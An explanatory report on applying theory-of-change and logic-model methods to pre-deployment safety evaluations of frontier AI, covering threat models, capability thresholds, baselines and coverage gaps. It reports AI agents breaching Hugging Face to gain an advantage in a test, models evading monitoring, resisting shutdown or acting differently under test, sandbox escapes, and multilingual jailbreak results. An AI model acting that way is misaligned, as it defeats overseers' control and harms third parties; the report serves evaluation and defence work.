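# Theory of change in the design of pre-deployment safety evaluations for frontier AI models

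## The causal chain behind a pre-deployment safety evaluation

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, done before an AI model's release to find out whether releasing it could lead to serious harm. Evaluators usually test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. They look for signs that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale. Some also study whether the model would deceive the people who run it.

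*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common designs. In the first, evaluators compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, for example, they infer that it adds no danger in biology. In the second, evaluators ask experts which skill would-be attackers usually lack, then test whether the model supplies it. In the third, which is the most direct and the most laborious, novices work through a harmless imitation of a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

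### Who runs the tests, and what follows from a result

Developers do much of this work themselves. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, describes in-house testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, both before and after release. Governments also have their own institutes. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also works with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISSI developed with Scale AI. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had settled a framework for testing American models' hacking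 abilities, which developers can choose to join.

Independent organisations make up the rest of the field. Some, such as METR and Transluce, are non-profits, while Goodfire is a commercial firm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in late 2026 that OpenAI had signed agreements giving these three and Apollo Research, another specialist in testing AI systems, access to unfinished models, source code and training data.

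The consequences of an evaluation result depend largely on the developer's own rules. By April 2025, at least six developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and decisions. The developer uses it to name in advance the abilities it would consider intolerable without stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for those safeguards or for a halt.

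The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows the intended sequence. For each area of risk, the company keeps a threat model, a description of who or what could cause the harm and by what steps. It derives a measurable threshold from the threat model and commits not to deploy a model that has passed the threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, for example, a High rating requires security controls and, before any outside release, safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the new version, noted that the document did not describe the tests in detail or yet specify the response to a Critical rating.

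That response mattered by 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further evaluations had led the company to rate its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards to the release. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was also rewriting the framework itself. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to public release. The company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

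Pre-deployment safety evaluations exist, and at least sometimes they lead to action. They may still fail to prevent harm, because many things have to go right after a laboratory test for it to prevent a crime or an accident.

### Theory of change and the logic model

People who run social programmes faced this problem decades earlier. A training scheme can spend its budget and fill its classrooms yet leave its clients no better off, and counting outcomes alone won't explain why. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss urged evaluators to start from the programme's theory of change, an explicit account of how its activities will bring about the outcome and what assumptions each step depends on.

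Weiss's example is a scheme that teaches disadvantaged young people a trade and the habits of working life so that they will find jobs. She broke it down into about fifteen small steps. The young people have to hear about the training, sign up, keep attending and absorb the lessons. Jobs must exist in the trade they learned, employers must hire them, and they must stay. Each step seems likely, but if 95 per cent of those who reached each one completed it, fewer than half would complete all fifteen. Weiss estimated that the best such programmes raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. In one San Diego programme that policy makers had celebrated, about 6 per cent more participants than controls were in work after two years, and some of that difference later faded.

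The theory might also be wrong even if the trainers do everything well. The young people may lack jobs because the local economy offers few, in which case better habits will not help. Weiss wanted evaluators to consider such rival explanations alongside the official one, and to spend their limited money on the links in doubt. She noted that evaluators of anti-smoking programmes only count how many people quit, because medical researchers established long ago how quitting affects health. Evaluators of AI models have few links that are as well established.

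Colleagues often hold different theories without knowing it, and she saw that the exercise could also reveal this. At an AI company, for example, the person who designs a test may believe it will decide whether the model is released, while the person in charge of the launch believes it will fill a chapter in the documentation. Both could work for months before they discover the disagreement.

A logic model is a theory of change set out as a table or diagram. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), written for people who run or fund social programmes, divides it into five parts. Inputs are the resources, such as staff, money and equipment. Activities are what the programme does with them. Outputs are the direct products, such as the number of classes held. Outcomes are changes in the participants' knowledge, behaviour or condition, and impact is the wider change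 in organisations, communities or systems. From left to right, the parts form a chain of if-then statements, such as "if we have these resources, we can do this work" and "if we do this work, we will deliver these products".

The guide illustrates this with a family in South Carolina who plan a winter trip to relatives in Iowa. The tickets are an output, a holiday that everyone enjoys is an outcome, and continued good relations in the family are the impact. The finished report of a safety evaluation is an output, like the tickets, but it is easier to mistake for an outcome.

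Drawing a causal diagram does not ensure that an evaluation tests it. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the researchers did not always explain how their data bore on the theory, though in at least one case the method had shown that part of a programme was unnecessary. In *Theory-Based Evaluation*, Rogers looked back on a chapter Weiss had written ten years earlier and found the approach commonplace and often simplistic in use. Weiss had warned in 1995 that people may state a theory so loosely that no data could count against it. The remedy is to write, next to each assumption, an observation that would refute it.

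### The pathway to harm and the pathway to action

A safety evaluation involves two causal chains that are easily confused. The pathway to harm is the sequence of steps by which a model's abilities or behaviour would lead to a specified injury. The pathway to action runs from a test result to a decision that prevents the injury. Evaluators need an accurate picture of the pathway to harm to test the right thing, but the test matters only if the pathway to action works.

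DualChem shows that a sound measurement can be several assumptions away from a harm. Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark's questions; they were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. The firm's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to learn how much help a novice could get from a model. But the benchmark, as FedScoop describes it, does not test novices. Inferring danger from a correct answer means assuming that a novice would have asked the question, would have understood the reply, could not have found it elsewhere, and was held back mainly by lack of knowledge. Any of these assumptions may be true, but the score alone is not evidence for them, and a developer who restricted a model because of the score could miss the real source of danger.

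An accurate test can still change nothing. The report may arrive after the launch, or reach people who have no power to delay it. The threshold may be so vague that the launch team can read any result as a pass. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests for dangerous abilities carry risks of their own, because evaluators deliberately bring out the dangerous behaviour, and that there is little purpose in running them without an enforceable plan for what happens after an alarming result. That may go slightly too far, since a published result can also have an effect if it leads a regulator or customer not mentioned in any plan to act.

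Weiss drew a related distinction in 1997 between a programme's implementation theory, the account of what staff will do, and its programme theory, the account of why this will work. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a later essay on her work, illustrates the distinction with a programme that runs as designed and gets good results, but not through the mechanisms its designers had in mind. Its implementation theory was right, but its programme theory was wrong. Evaluators of AI models could find themselves in the same position. If a company tests, reports and restricts on schedule and no disaster follows, the restrictions may have prevented one, or the model may have been harmless all along.

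If one pathway fails, strength in the other cannot make up for it. An evaluation that wrongly finds a model safe may even do more damage at a company that takes its evaluations seriously, because staff there will relax other precautions in response.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Describing the pathway to harm requires terms for what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research built their framework by starting from an AI system's effects on the world and tracing their causes backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, its propensities and its affordances, meaning the tools, access and opportunities it has. Its capabilities and propensities depend on the internal structure it acquired in training, which in turn depends on the learning process, computing power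 and data. The chain begins with human decisions about security, about the design of training and deployment, and about the institutions that govern all of this.

An evaluator can step in at many of these points, which correspond to the framework's five kinds of audit: those of the system itself, security, deployment plans, training plans and governance. A pre-deployment evaluation mostly belongs to the first kind. It examines the system and leaves the rest of the chain to others, which is one reason a good result cannot certify a release by itself. For instance, thieves who copy the model can use it without the developer's filters.

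Sharkey and colleagues divide capabilities, the things a system is able to do, into three kinds because ability depends on circumstances. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable tools and access. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do now, with what it has. A system trained to browse the web, for example, cannot do so without an internet connection. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do after obtaining more tools from its current situation. Their example was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could use web access to find a calculator.

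Release changes a model's affordances but not its absolute capabilities. Before release, only a few testers use the model. Afterward, the public can use it and will connect it to software that the testers never tried. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommended an audit whenever a developer proposes to widen a system's affordances, whether or not the developer calls the change a deployment. They also treated the system as more than the model. For example, a model with a hacking tool's manual in its standing instructions may be able to do things that the model alone could not.

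The gap between contextual and reachable capabilities is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI concluded that a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, is not enough by itself to contain very capable models. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox. A list of the tools evaluators gave a model therefore does not fully describe what the model could do during the test.

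A propensity is how a system tends to behave, while a capability is what it can do. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, usually declined to write harmful material, but users who tricked it into complying showed that it had been able to all along. Sharkey and colleagues argue that capabilities are easier to test for, because one success in any setting proves that a system can do something, whereas supporting a claim about its tendencies requires a representative sample of all the settings it will meet.

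Completing a task proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been prompted badly. In elicitation, evaluators try to get a model to show its full ability by varying the instructions, giving it suitable tools or training it further on the task. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that further training gives a rough upper bound on what users could achieve through prompting alone. Because observing a system's behaviour can't conclusively show that an ability is absent, they looked to research on the internal workings of models for better evidence, though they called the methods of 2023 inadequate.

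Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools. The amount of uplift depends heavily on the comparison. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, and by that definition a library also provides uplift. A stricter test gives the comparison group a search engine and perhaps an older AI model, and measures only what the new model adds.

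A safeguard is any measure that keeps an ability from leading to harm. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its propensities, while filters, access limits and usage monitoring change its affordances. None of these removes the ability, so testing the model without safeguards measures something different from testing the protected product. The safeguards also need their own tests. Business Standard reported Anthropic's argument that single prompts and refusal rates may miss how models behave in real use. For example, a model may well refuse a blunt request but then supply the same material to a user who gradually changes the context.

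### A logic model for an invented ransomware evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help an unskilled criminal group carry out ransomware attacks, which lock an organisation's files and demand money to release them. In this invented example, the developer uses an ordinary evaluation design, a threat simulation with a comparison group. Volunteers attack dummy organisations on a closed network, where their program locks nothing of value.

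| Part of the logic model | In this evaluation |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Access to the model without its refusals; volunteers with no security training; the practice network; security specialists; several weeks before the planned release; a capability threshold agreed in writing |
| Activities | Specialists set the model up with suitable tools. They assign volunteers at random to teams that have web search alone or web search and the model, and record how far each team gets |
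| Outputs | Success rates for both sets of teams, the difference between them, and a report with the specialists' judgement on the threshold |
| Outcomes | The executives responsible for the release strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or delay. Unskilled groups then get little more from the released model than from a web search |
| Impact | Fewer organisations lose money or services to ransomware than if the developer had released the model as first planned |

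The Kellogg guide defines outcomes as changes in the people a programme serves. In this evaluation, the outcomes row covers changes in the behaviour of the executives who decide on the release and, after them, of the criminals who find the product less useful than they had hoped. It leaves out the volunteers because the exercise is not meant to change them.

The next table covers the links one at a time, first the pathway to harm that the evaluators have in mind and then the arrows of the logic model.

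| Link | Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ability → a more capable group | Lack of skill is what holds unskilled groups back | Police files show that groups with bought-in expertise failed just as often, for want of money or contacts |
| More capable group → attempted attacks | Such groups would choose this model and persist with it | Investigators find that they rent finished ransomware from other criminals and have no use for a model |
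| Attempted attacks → successful attacks | Real defences are no better than those on the practice network | Teams that had succeeded fail once specialists add the monitoring that an ordinary firm has |
| Successful attacks → serious loss | The victims within reach cannot recover quickly | Insurers' records show that such victims restore their files at little cost |
| Inputs → activities | Staff, access and time suffice to bring out the model's full ability | A second team with more time or better tools gets clearly higher success rates from the same model |
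| Activities → outputs | The difference between the teams comes from the model | Some of the web-only teams had used another AI model, or the difference disappears when evaluators repeat the exercise |
| Outputs → a changed decision | The report reaches people who can hold the release, in time, and the threshold binds them | The result crosses the threshold and the release goes ahead on the planned day with the planned safeguards |
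| Changed decision → less help for criminals | The safeguards withstand people who try to get round them | Testers playing the criminals recover most of the lost help from the released product |
| Less help → fewer losses | The groups cannot get equal help elsewhere | An equally able model without safeguards is free to download |

The breaks can lead to different mistakes. If lack of skill was never the obstacle, a large difference between the teams is a false alarm, and the developer pays for safeguards that protect nobody. Poor elicitation produces false comfort, which is more dangerous and harder to notice, because a team that has failed to bring out an ability sees the same thing as a team testing a model that lacks it.

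Evidence on the links also comes from different places. Within a few weeks, evaluators can bring in a second elicitation team, repeat the exercise or attack the safeguards. But most of the pathway to harm lies outside their laboratory. Detectives, insurers and the specialists whom victims call for help know why ransomware groups fail. An evaluation designed without them is likely to rest on guesses where the table lists police files and insurance records as the evidence needed.

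The last link is the hardest to test, because the impact consists of attacks that do not happen. National ransomware totals are of little help, for reasons Weiss gave about figures of this kind. Totals for a whole population hardly move when a programme reaches only a small part of it, and when they do move, the cause may be something else, which for ransomware could be a police operation or a change in how easily criminals can collect a ransom. The evaluators therefore have to test each intermediate link separately and rest their case on those results.

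Weiss also advised evaluators to follow several theories at once, since one programme may work by more than one route. For example, withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download, but the same evaluation result could still prompt a warning to hospitals and small firms, or persuade legislators that the problem is real. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) counts such effects on governance among the indirect benefits of evaluation. A developer who wants a result to have these effects should plan from the start to report it to those audiences, not only in a confidential memo to the release team.

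Only an unwelcome result tests the link between an evaluation report and the release decision. If a developer evaluates ten models in a row, finds each of them below the threshold and releases them all, nobody, including the developer, learns whether the company would hold a model back. Executives can rehearse with an invented bad result, or state in advance who would decide and by when. Until a real bad result occurs, outsiders can judge how the company would respond only from these preparations.

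## Threat models: working back from a harm to a capability threshold

A company can promise to hold back a model after a bad test result only if it has decided beforehand which results are bad. To decide this, evaluators start from a harm, identify who would cause it and what stands in their way, and then work out which model capability would remove that obstacle. Their account of how the harm would happen is the threat model, and the capability they identify becomes the capability threshold.

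*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how developers can write a "threat profile". The profile lists the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how far the model could help with each task, and the harm that would result. NIST recommends writing it before training begins, based on what similar models already in use can do, and then estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

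### From a harm to a missing skill

A threat model starts with the scale of the harm, because that determines which cases deserve the effort. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the earlier example of unskilled criminals using a model for ransomware, locking one hospital's files would fall far below that bar, so a developer applying it would need a scenario in which such attacks hit a great many organisations. NIST sets no such bar, and its guidelines extend to sexual images of real people who did not consent, so a developer who follows them also has to consider much smaller incidents.

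The same ability poses different risks depending on who uses it. NIST gives the example of software that finds security flaws automatically, which a criminal gang and a state would use differently, so each needs its own profile. In the ransomware case, the actor might be a small group with a few thousand dollars and no security training. The developer also needs a rough idea of how many such groups exist and how badly they want to succeed.

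The next question is what the group already has. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article for the Washington research institute CSIS, compares a harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs missing. The rungs are expertise, money, materials and access, and a model may supply some of the missing ones. Musheno describes researchers who used AI models in 2026 to design viruses that attack bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These researchers were experts with a laboratory, specially trained models and a supplier of DNA. A novice with the same models would still lack most of the resources needed.

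The evaluators then write out the steps leading to the harm and look for the one that stops this actor. The Frontier Model Forum calls such a step a bottleneck. For example, an unskilled group can rent ransomware from other criminals and may know how to collect the ransom, but it may fail to get past an ordinary firm's defences.

Evaluators make a factual claim when they choose a bottleneck, and they can get it wrong. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the multi-stage work. A developer who believes that novices lack written instructions would find the first result alarming, while one who believes that they lack hands-on skill would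 be somewhat reassured by the second. That reassurance is limited because the trial used models from mid-2025 and a study of that size could miss a modest effect.

The Frontier Model Forum gives an example of the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a model is safe because it fails one test. Experts agree that thinking up a new biological threat is one bottleneck, but a model that fails a test of this may still help an attacker in another way that nobody has tested.

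Finally, the evaluators decide how much ability would remove the bottleneck. According to the Forum, developers sometimes use expert performance as the threshold. By this standard, the bottleneck remains if novices using the model still do much worse than experts. This assumes that people well below expert level pose no unacceptable risk, which is more plausible for a weapon that requires years of training than for a fraud that takes an afternoon.

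For the ransomware case, the resulting threshold might be that the model enables people without security training to break into firms with ordinary defenses about as often as experienced criminals do, when they could not do so with the tools they already had. Most of the difficulty is in establishing what they could do with those existing tools.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. NIST limits its guidelines to this added risk and tells developers to consider the alternatives already open to an attacker, including existing AI models. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains that the second draft, which drew on comments from more than 70 experts, put more emphasis on this point. The reasoning seems sound, because withholding a model protects nobody if a search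 engine already provides the same help.

But "what exists without it" can mean several things. Suppose that, out of 100 volunteers, 10 complete a practice attack with the tools of 2021, 25 with everything on the market today, and 30 with a new model. The model enables 20 more people to succeed than the 2021 tools, but only 5 more than today's. A developer whose threshold is 10 more people would restrict the model if it used the 2021 baseline and release it if it used today's, even though the test results are the same.

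A moving baseline can also miss risk that accumulates across models. Suppose the figure rose from 10 to 25 because three earlier models each added five successes. Each would have passed, as would the new one, because every model joined the baseline for the next as soon as it was on the market. Together, the four models would have tripled the number of successful attackers, from 10 to 30, without any developer crossing a threshold.

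A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes less and less informative about the developer's decision. If the earlier models are free to download, holding back the new one can prevent at most the last five successes. The 2021 comparison measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, and the comparison with today's tools measures how much this release would change it. A developer needs both figures and has to say which one the threshold uses.

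For its lower biological threshold, OpenAI compares the model against a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. It takes other developers' models into account later, when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and, to avoid a race to the bottom, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition slows such a race but may not stop it. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could keep its safeguards slightly stronger than those of the least careful company while all of them weakened their safeguards over time.

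The baseline depends on the actor as well as the year. For a teenager with a laptop, it is a search engine and a free chatbot. A state weapons programme has its own specialists, so a model that greatly helps the teenager may add nothing to what the programme can already do. Some advanced advice helps the programme but not the teenager, because using it requires a laboratory.

### How developers word their thresholds

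Few published thresholds contain all the parts of the derivation. The Frontier Model Forum gives a typical example from six developers' frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In OpenAI's framework, High means a model significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and Critical means it creates a new kind without ready precedent. The table breaks these definitions into the parts of a threat model.

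| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | What the model makes possible | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's example | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | Creating and deploying a weapon | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "Novice" with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known threat | How much help is "meaningful"; whether the novice could deploy the result |
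| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or no person at all | None | A highly dangerous new threat, or production from start to finish without people | The expert's resources |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | None | "Existing bottlenecks", undated | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws | Who attacks, and what they already have |
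| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | No person needed | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or new kinds of attack from a general instruction | What the attacker wants |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | OpenAI's own researchers | Their work in 2024 | The equivalent of a capable mid-career assistant for each researcher | Who suffers harm, and how |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | No person needed | Pace of research in 2024 | Fully automated AI research, for instance a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | The steps from faster research to injury |

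Small differences in a threshold's wording can change whether a model crosses it. A model that helps a novice make a weapon but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, but not the threshold in the Forum's example. OpenAI's version is more cautious in this case. It also specifies a baseline, so evaluators can't choose whichever comparison group they like. Both thresholds depend on a word, "meaningful" or "significantly", that someone has to turn into a number before a test can show whether a model has crossed them.

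OpenAI describes the harm associated with each threshold in a separate column of its table. For the Critical level in biology, for example, it mentions millions of deaths. For self-improvement, the danger is that new risks might appear faster than the company's oversight can handle them, so this threshold serves more as an early warning than as the last barrier before a specific harm.

The two levels also need different evidence. Since High concerns threats that already exist, developers can study past attacks to learn what stopped people. Critical threats by definition have no close precedents, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Identifying the bottleneck at that level therefore depends largely on expert judgement. OpenAI has now applied this part of the framework to a real model in its cybersecurity rating of Astra. Shortly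 before that rating, in August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the framework dated from 2023, when no model was near the upper thresholds.

The developers also differ in what they require once a model crosses a threshold. According to the Forum, some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the overall risk with safeguards in place. If the safeguards are prescribed, a gap in the original threat model carries over into them. A second assessment gives the developer a chance to notice the gap, if the assessors look beyond the original scenario.

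### When the model is the actor

The discussion so far assumes a person who wants to do harm. Criminals leave evidence, such as police files, court records and failed attempts. NIST recommends using such material to write threat profiles. It also warns that developers may be unable to replicate a real attacker's time, expertise and infrastructure, and that a realistic imitation can be too dangerous to attempt.

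A misaligned model, one that does not behave as its developers and users intended, can cause harm without a malicious user. It need not be more capable than an aligned model. Musheno points out that a model can also be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it follows a criminal's instructions.

Almost every step of the derivation is harder if the model is the actor. Its aims are uncertain. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were seeking an advantage in a test, a motive unlikely to appear in any profile of cybercriminals. The model's resources change with each new tool it can use. Many of the obstacles that hold people back, such as fear of prison or the need to recruit accomplices, may not apply to it, while others, such as the lack of a body, may matter more. It may also take a route that no human attacker would bother with.

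OpenAI deals with part of this by tying its misalignment safeguards to its misuse thresholds. A model with High cybersecurity ability that can also work for long periods without direction might evade the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses such a model widely inside the company. This is sensible, since a rogue model would need many of the skills a criminal needs, but it covers only the routes to harm that depend on skills the company already tracks.

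OpenAI places other risks in what it calls research categories, which it studies without binding thresholds. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to perform differently in tests than in use, and to undermine its safeguards. In 2025 the company considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and self-replication too immature for full tracking.

A developer can try to block something that all routes to a harm need, such as a way out of the computing environment or enough time without detection, instead of listing every route. OpenAI moved in this direction after the July breach. In November 2026, it described several layers of protection whose relative weight changes over a model's life. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Monitoring requires that the model's reasoning and actions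 reveal what it is doing, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI therefore measures this as well. Blocking a shared requirement takes a much less detailed threat model than listing every route, but it still depends on the developer knowing every way out of the environment.

The threat model also affects when testing must happen. Misuse by the public begins with release, so a test shortly before release can be early enough. A misaligned model could do damage while the company is still training or testing it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development for models that reach its Critical capability threshold, whether or not it plans to release them.

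### Harms that nobody listed

Evaluators test only for the harms in the threat model, so if a harm is missing, they will not test for it and the final report will not show the omission. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a threat model covers and the people who will use the system.

He takes his precedents from older fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves exploited faulty installations and careless procedures, which the cryptographers had not studied. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, had a similar history. Manufacturers' calibration tests were sound for the people they included,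 but those people were mostly light-skinned. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad disputes the claim that automated testing makes human testers unnecessary. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into unsafe answers, and on standard benchmarks programs now find more weaknesses than people do, faster and at lower cost. But a benchmark starts from a fixed list of harms, and a program that searches the list more thoroughly cannot detect that a harm is missing from it, even with more computing power.

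To see whether a gap persists in practice, he took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark, and had a program translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He gave all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and another program labelled the answers safe or unsafe. He then set aside 25 requests about copyright, because they turned out to measure whether the model could write fluently in each language. On the remaining 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages were unsafe (9.3 per cent).

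The result is worth taking seriously as a warning, but little more. The experiment tested one small model, no native speaker checked the labels, and the 375 prompts are five translations of the same 75 requests, so they carry less independent information than their number suggests. It also doesn't match the argument well, because every harm in it was already on HarmBench's list and only the language was missing. Once a person added the language, an automated procedure found the failures in about two hours on a consumer computer. Gaikwad would accept much of this, since he wants people to extend the threat model and programs to search it. But the experiment does not show that a program could never propose a missing harm. He says that a program doing so would count against his argument, but he did not test whether one could.

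Automated search may be better at finding unknown routes to a known harm than at finding unknown harms. When OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from a sandbox, it specifies the outcome but not the method, so the models may well find a way out that no engineer had imagined. The test will not reveal harms other than escape that the company should have been worrying about.

Developers can also wait for harms to appear after release and then add them to the list. Gaikwad grants that this works to a degree. In 2023, researchers measured a 79 per cent success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in languages other than English, far above anything in his own results, and he attributes the improvement to such corrections. However, the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so harms to people elsewhere are slow to enter them. For the severe harms in developers' frameworks,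 a simpler objection is that the first incident may be catastrophic.

No procedure can prove that a threat model is complete, but developers can disclose its limits. NIST asks them to document how they chose their threat profiles and why they consider the coverage adequate, and to plan for additions. Gaikwad wants benchmark designers to declare which languages, legal systems and settings they have left out, and wants steady funding for evaluators from those settings. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers usually test each model alone, while an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details.

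### A short list of severe harms, and what it omits

Developers leave some harms out on purpose. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and one that people could not cause in the same way without frontier AI.

The company argues that only a few abilities pose new risks of this size, and that a high bar lets it give them the attention their severity warrants. Its usage policies and ordinary safeguards cover other harms. Each entry also needs a threat model, tests and prepared safeguards, and a team that must do this for forty harms will probably do it badly for the five that could kill thousands of people. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the 2025 revision for its clearer categories and its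 emphasis on dangers such as models evading their safeguards.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. The earlier version of the framework had tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs and actions. OpenAI removed it without making it a research category, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the remedies lie with society as a whole. The second reason is weak because, although society may well have to supply most of the defences against manipulation, it is the developer who has early access to the model and could measure how persuasive it is.

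The criteria also exclude some harms for reasons unrelated to their size. Damage that builds up slowly and could in principle be repaired does not qualify, however large it becomes. An ability that nobody knows how to measure does not qualify either. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological dangers to its research categories partly because much of the information needed to study nuclear weapons development is secret, so the company cannot study it fully outside a classified setting. That is a fair reason for a private company to want government help, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the ability is.

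OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, uses a longer list that includes harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Assessing manipulation is evidently feasible when regulations require it. The short list is easier to defend as a set of reasons for stopping a launch than as a limit on what to test for, because a test that takes few resources may show that a harm thought unlikely belongs on the list after all.

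In late 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Before going past the first limit, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. Because such a threshold needs no list of harms, it could stop a model whose dangerous ability nobody had thought of. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that perplexity has practical defects. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. And a perplexity score does not specify an actor, steps or a bottleneck, so a developer who crosses the limit would still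 need a threat model to work out which safeguards to build.

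## Turning a threshold into tests and pass criteria

To test a threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice", evaluators have to replace each term with something they can measure. If any replacement is poor, they can run the test flawlessly and still learn little about the threshold.

A model crosses the ransomware threshold if it enables people without security training to break into ordinary firms about as often as experienced criminals do. Breaking into the practice network is the proxy task, a safe stand-in for the crime. "People without security training" becomes a recruitment rule, such as having taken no more than one computing course. "Ordinary" becomes a list of defences that specialists install on the network. "About as often" might become four-fifths of the success rate that professional testers achieve there. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for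 offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial for the British government's AI testing body, involved similar choices. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked through cybersecurity challenges meant to show how much AI helps attackers below expert level.

### What a proxy task can show

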